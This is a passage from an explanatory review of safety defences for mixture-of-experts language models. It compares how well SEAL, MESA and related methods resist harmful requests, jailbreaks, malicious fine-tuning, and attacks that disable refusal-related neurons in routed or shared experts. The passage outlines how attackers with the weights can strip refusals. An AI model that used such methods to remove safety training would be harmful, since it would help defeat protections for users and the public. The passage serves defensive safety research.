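SEAL worked best on plain harmful requests, where it cut DeepSeekMoE's compliance from 61.3% to 8.5%, a large change for an adapter with so few parameters. It protected less well against jailbreaks, and malicious fine-tuning undid most of its benefit. After such fine-tuning, DeepSeekMoE complied with 86.5% of harmful requests with SEAL and 94.1% without it. SEAL++ was rarely much better than SEAL, and it made GLM less resistant to malicious fine-tuning than SEAL did.

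The averages for general ability call for some caution. The paper's scores on individual tests for the original DeepSeekMoE and GLM average 41.9% and 58.5%, two to three points below the figures in the table. SEAL also raised TruthfulQA scores in all four models, by about two to eight points, and in Qwen3.5's average that gain offset small losses in mathematics and factual recall. As with MESA, the results do not include over-refusal.

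### Always running and always deciding

The argument for SEAL is that an attacker cannot route around an expert that runs on every token. That is true as long as the attacker leaves the expert in place, but the layer adds the shared expert's output to those of the routed experts. If the shared expert contributes +0.4 to the simplified refusal score and the routed experts contribute −0.9, the total is

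0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5

and the model complies. Raising the shared expert's contribution to +1.0 would make the model refuse that request, but another selection of routed experts might contribute −1.2. To settle the outcome every time, the shared expert would need to outweigh the worst selection the router could make, and to push that hard only on harmful prompts. Otherwise it would cause a great deal of over-refusal. It would also have to recognise the harm from an internal state that attention and earlier layers have already shaped.

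The jailbreak results are a fair test of this, because jailbreaks change no weights. SEAL's adapter ran on every token, yet Qwen1.5-MoE still complied with 57.5% of the jailbreaks and DeepSeekMoE with 46.8%. The malicious fine-tuning results are harder to interpret, because the attack trained the shared experts along with everything else. It may have overwritten their safety training or made the rest of the model outweigh it. Restoring the shared experts' weights from before the attack would show which happened.

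Meng and colleagues also disabled the routed-expert neurons that responded most differently to harmful prompts. This removes much of the routed experts' contribution to refusal and leaves the shared expert intact. The table gives compliance rates after this attack.

| Model | Plain requests, original (%) | Plain requests, SEAL (%) | Jailbreaks, original (%) | Jailbreaks, SEAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
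| Qwen1.5-MoE | 39.4 | 14.8 | 67.1 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 74.2 | 13.8 | 88.1 | 54.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.0 | 25.5 | 58.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 38.2 | 49.1 |

In DeepSeekMoE, the shared experts made up for most of what the routed experts had lost, which is the best evidence for SEAL. But Qwen3.5 was less safe with SEAL than without it, and so was GLM on jailbreak requests. Qwen3.5's shared expert is only 512 neurons wide, about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5-MoE's. Meng and colleagues suggest that training it changed the routing or activity that had supported refusal in the routed experts. As with adapters in the attention layers, this can happen even though the router's weights stay frozen.

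These experiments disabled neurons inside experts and did not force the router to select different experts. The claim that SEAL works whatever the router selects therefore rests on the layer's design. Running Jiang and colleagues' attack on the same models would test that claim directly. An attacker with the weights can also target the shared experts. Disabling the corresponding neurons there raised compliance from 8.5% to 21.1% in DeepSeekMoE with SEAL.

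### Training shared and routed experts together

The shared expert may not be enough without the routed experts, so a developer could train both. Meng and colleagues tried this on Qwen1.5-MoE, using SEAL++'s settings throughout. The three routed experts that responded most to harmful prompts had about as many trained parameters as the shared expert, and the top ten had four to five times as many. The middle column shows results after the attacker disabled safety-related neurons in both kinds of expert.

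| Experts trained | Plain requests (%) | Plain requests, neurons disabled (%) | Jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 26.3 | 66.4 |
| 3 routed | 22.2 | 25.9 | 66.0 |
| 10 routed | 18.8 | 27.0 | 63.7 |
| Shared only | 13.1 | 16.6 | 56.5 |
| Shared and 3 routed | 8.2 | 4.8 | 61.8 |
| Shared and 10 routed | 8.9 | 4.9 | 62.8 |

A small amount of training worked better in the shared expert than in a few routed experts. Training both worked best on plain requests, but it improved resistance to jailbreaks only about half as much as training the shared expert alone. This doesn't settle the comparison with MESA, which trains hundreds of experts. The two papers used different models and judges, and nobody has published a test of both methods on one model.

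The paper's abstract presents the 4.8% figure as the result of combining SEAL with a router-level defence. However, the experiment trained routed experts but not the router, so it did not test SEAL with SafeMoE or with RASA's router training. The discussion section leaves such combinations to future work. Combining the methods is plausible because SafeMoE could keep harmful prompts on their usual routes while SEAL strengthens the expert that runs on all of them. But a shared-expert adapter can change the routing, so a developer would probably have to install it before recording the routes that SafeMoE preserves.

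### Who would apply each method

MESA suits the developer of a model, or a company with similar resources, because it retrains hundreds of experts and the router, for which the researchers used eight large processors. SEAL takes fewer resources to install. Meng and colleagues offer ready-made adapters of 75 to 135 MB for their four models, and a hosting company can merge one into the weights with no extra computation per answer. For any other model, the company would have to train its own adapter, and Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B have no shared expert to train.

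A provider that fine-tunes models for customers would also need to protect the model's safety during that training, for example with SafeMoE, or test the fine-tuned model and reapply the safety training afterwards. If the publisher released the original model before adding either method, anyone who wants a less safe model can download that version. If the publisher adds one before the first release, every user starts with the safer model, but anyone can still fine-tune it.

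Besides training a model to refuse, a publisher could remove its dangerous knowledge, so that it has less to reveal if someone removes the refusals. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into a few experts, which the publisher can then delete. For Qwen3.5, this reduced the score on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the score on general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Deleting knowledge would not help with harmful requests that need no special expertise, such as writing a threatening letter.
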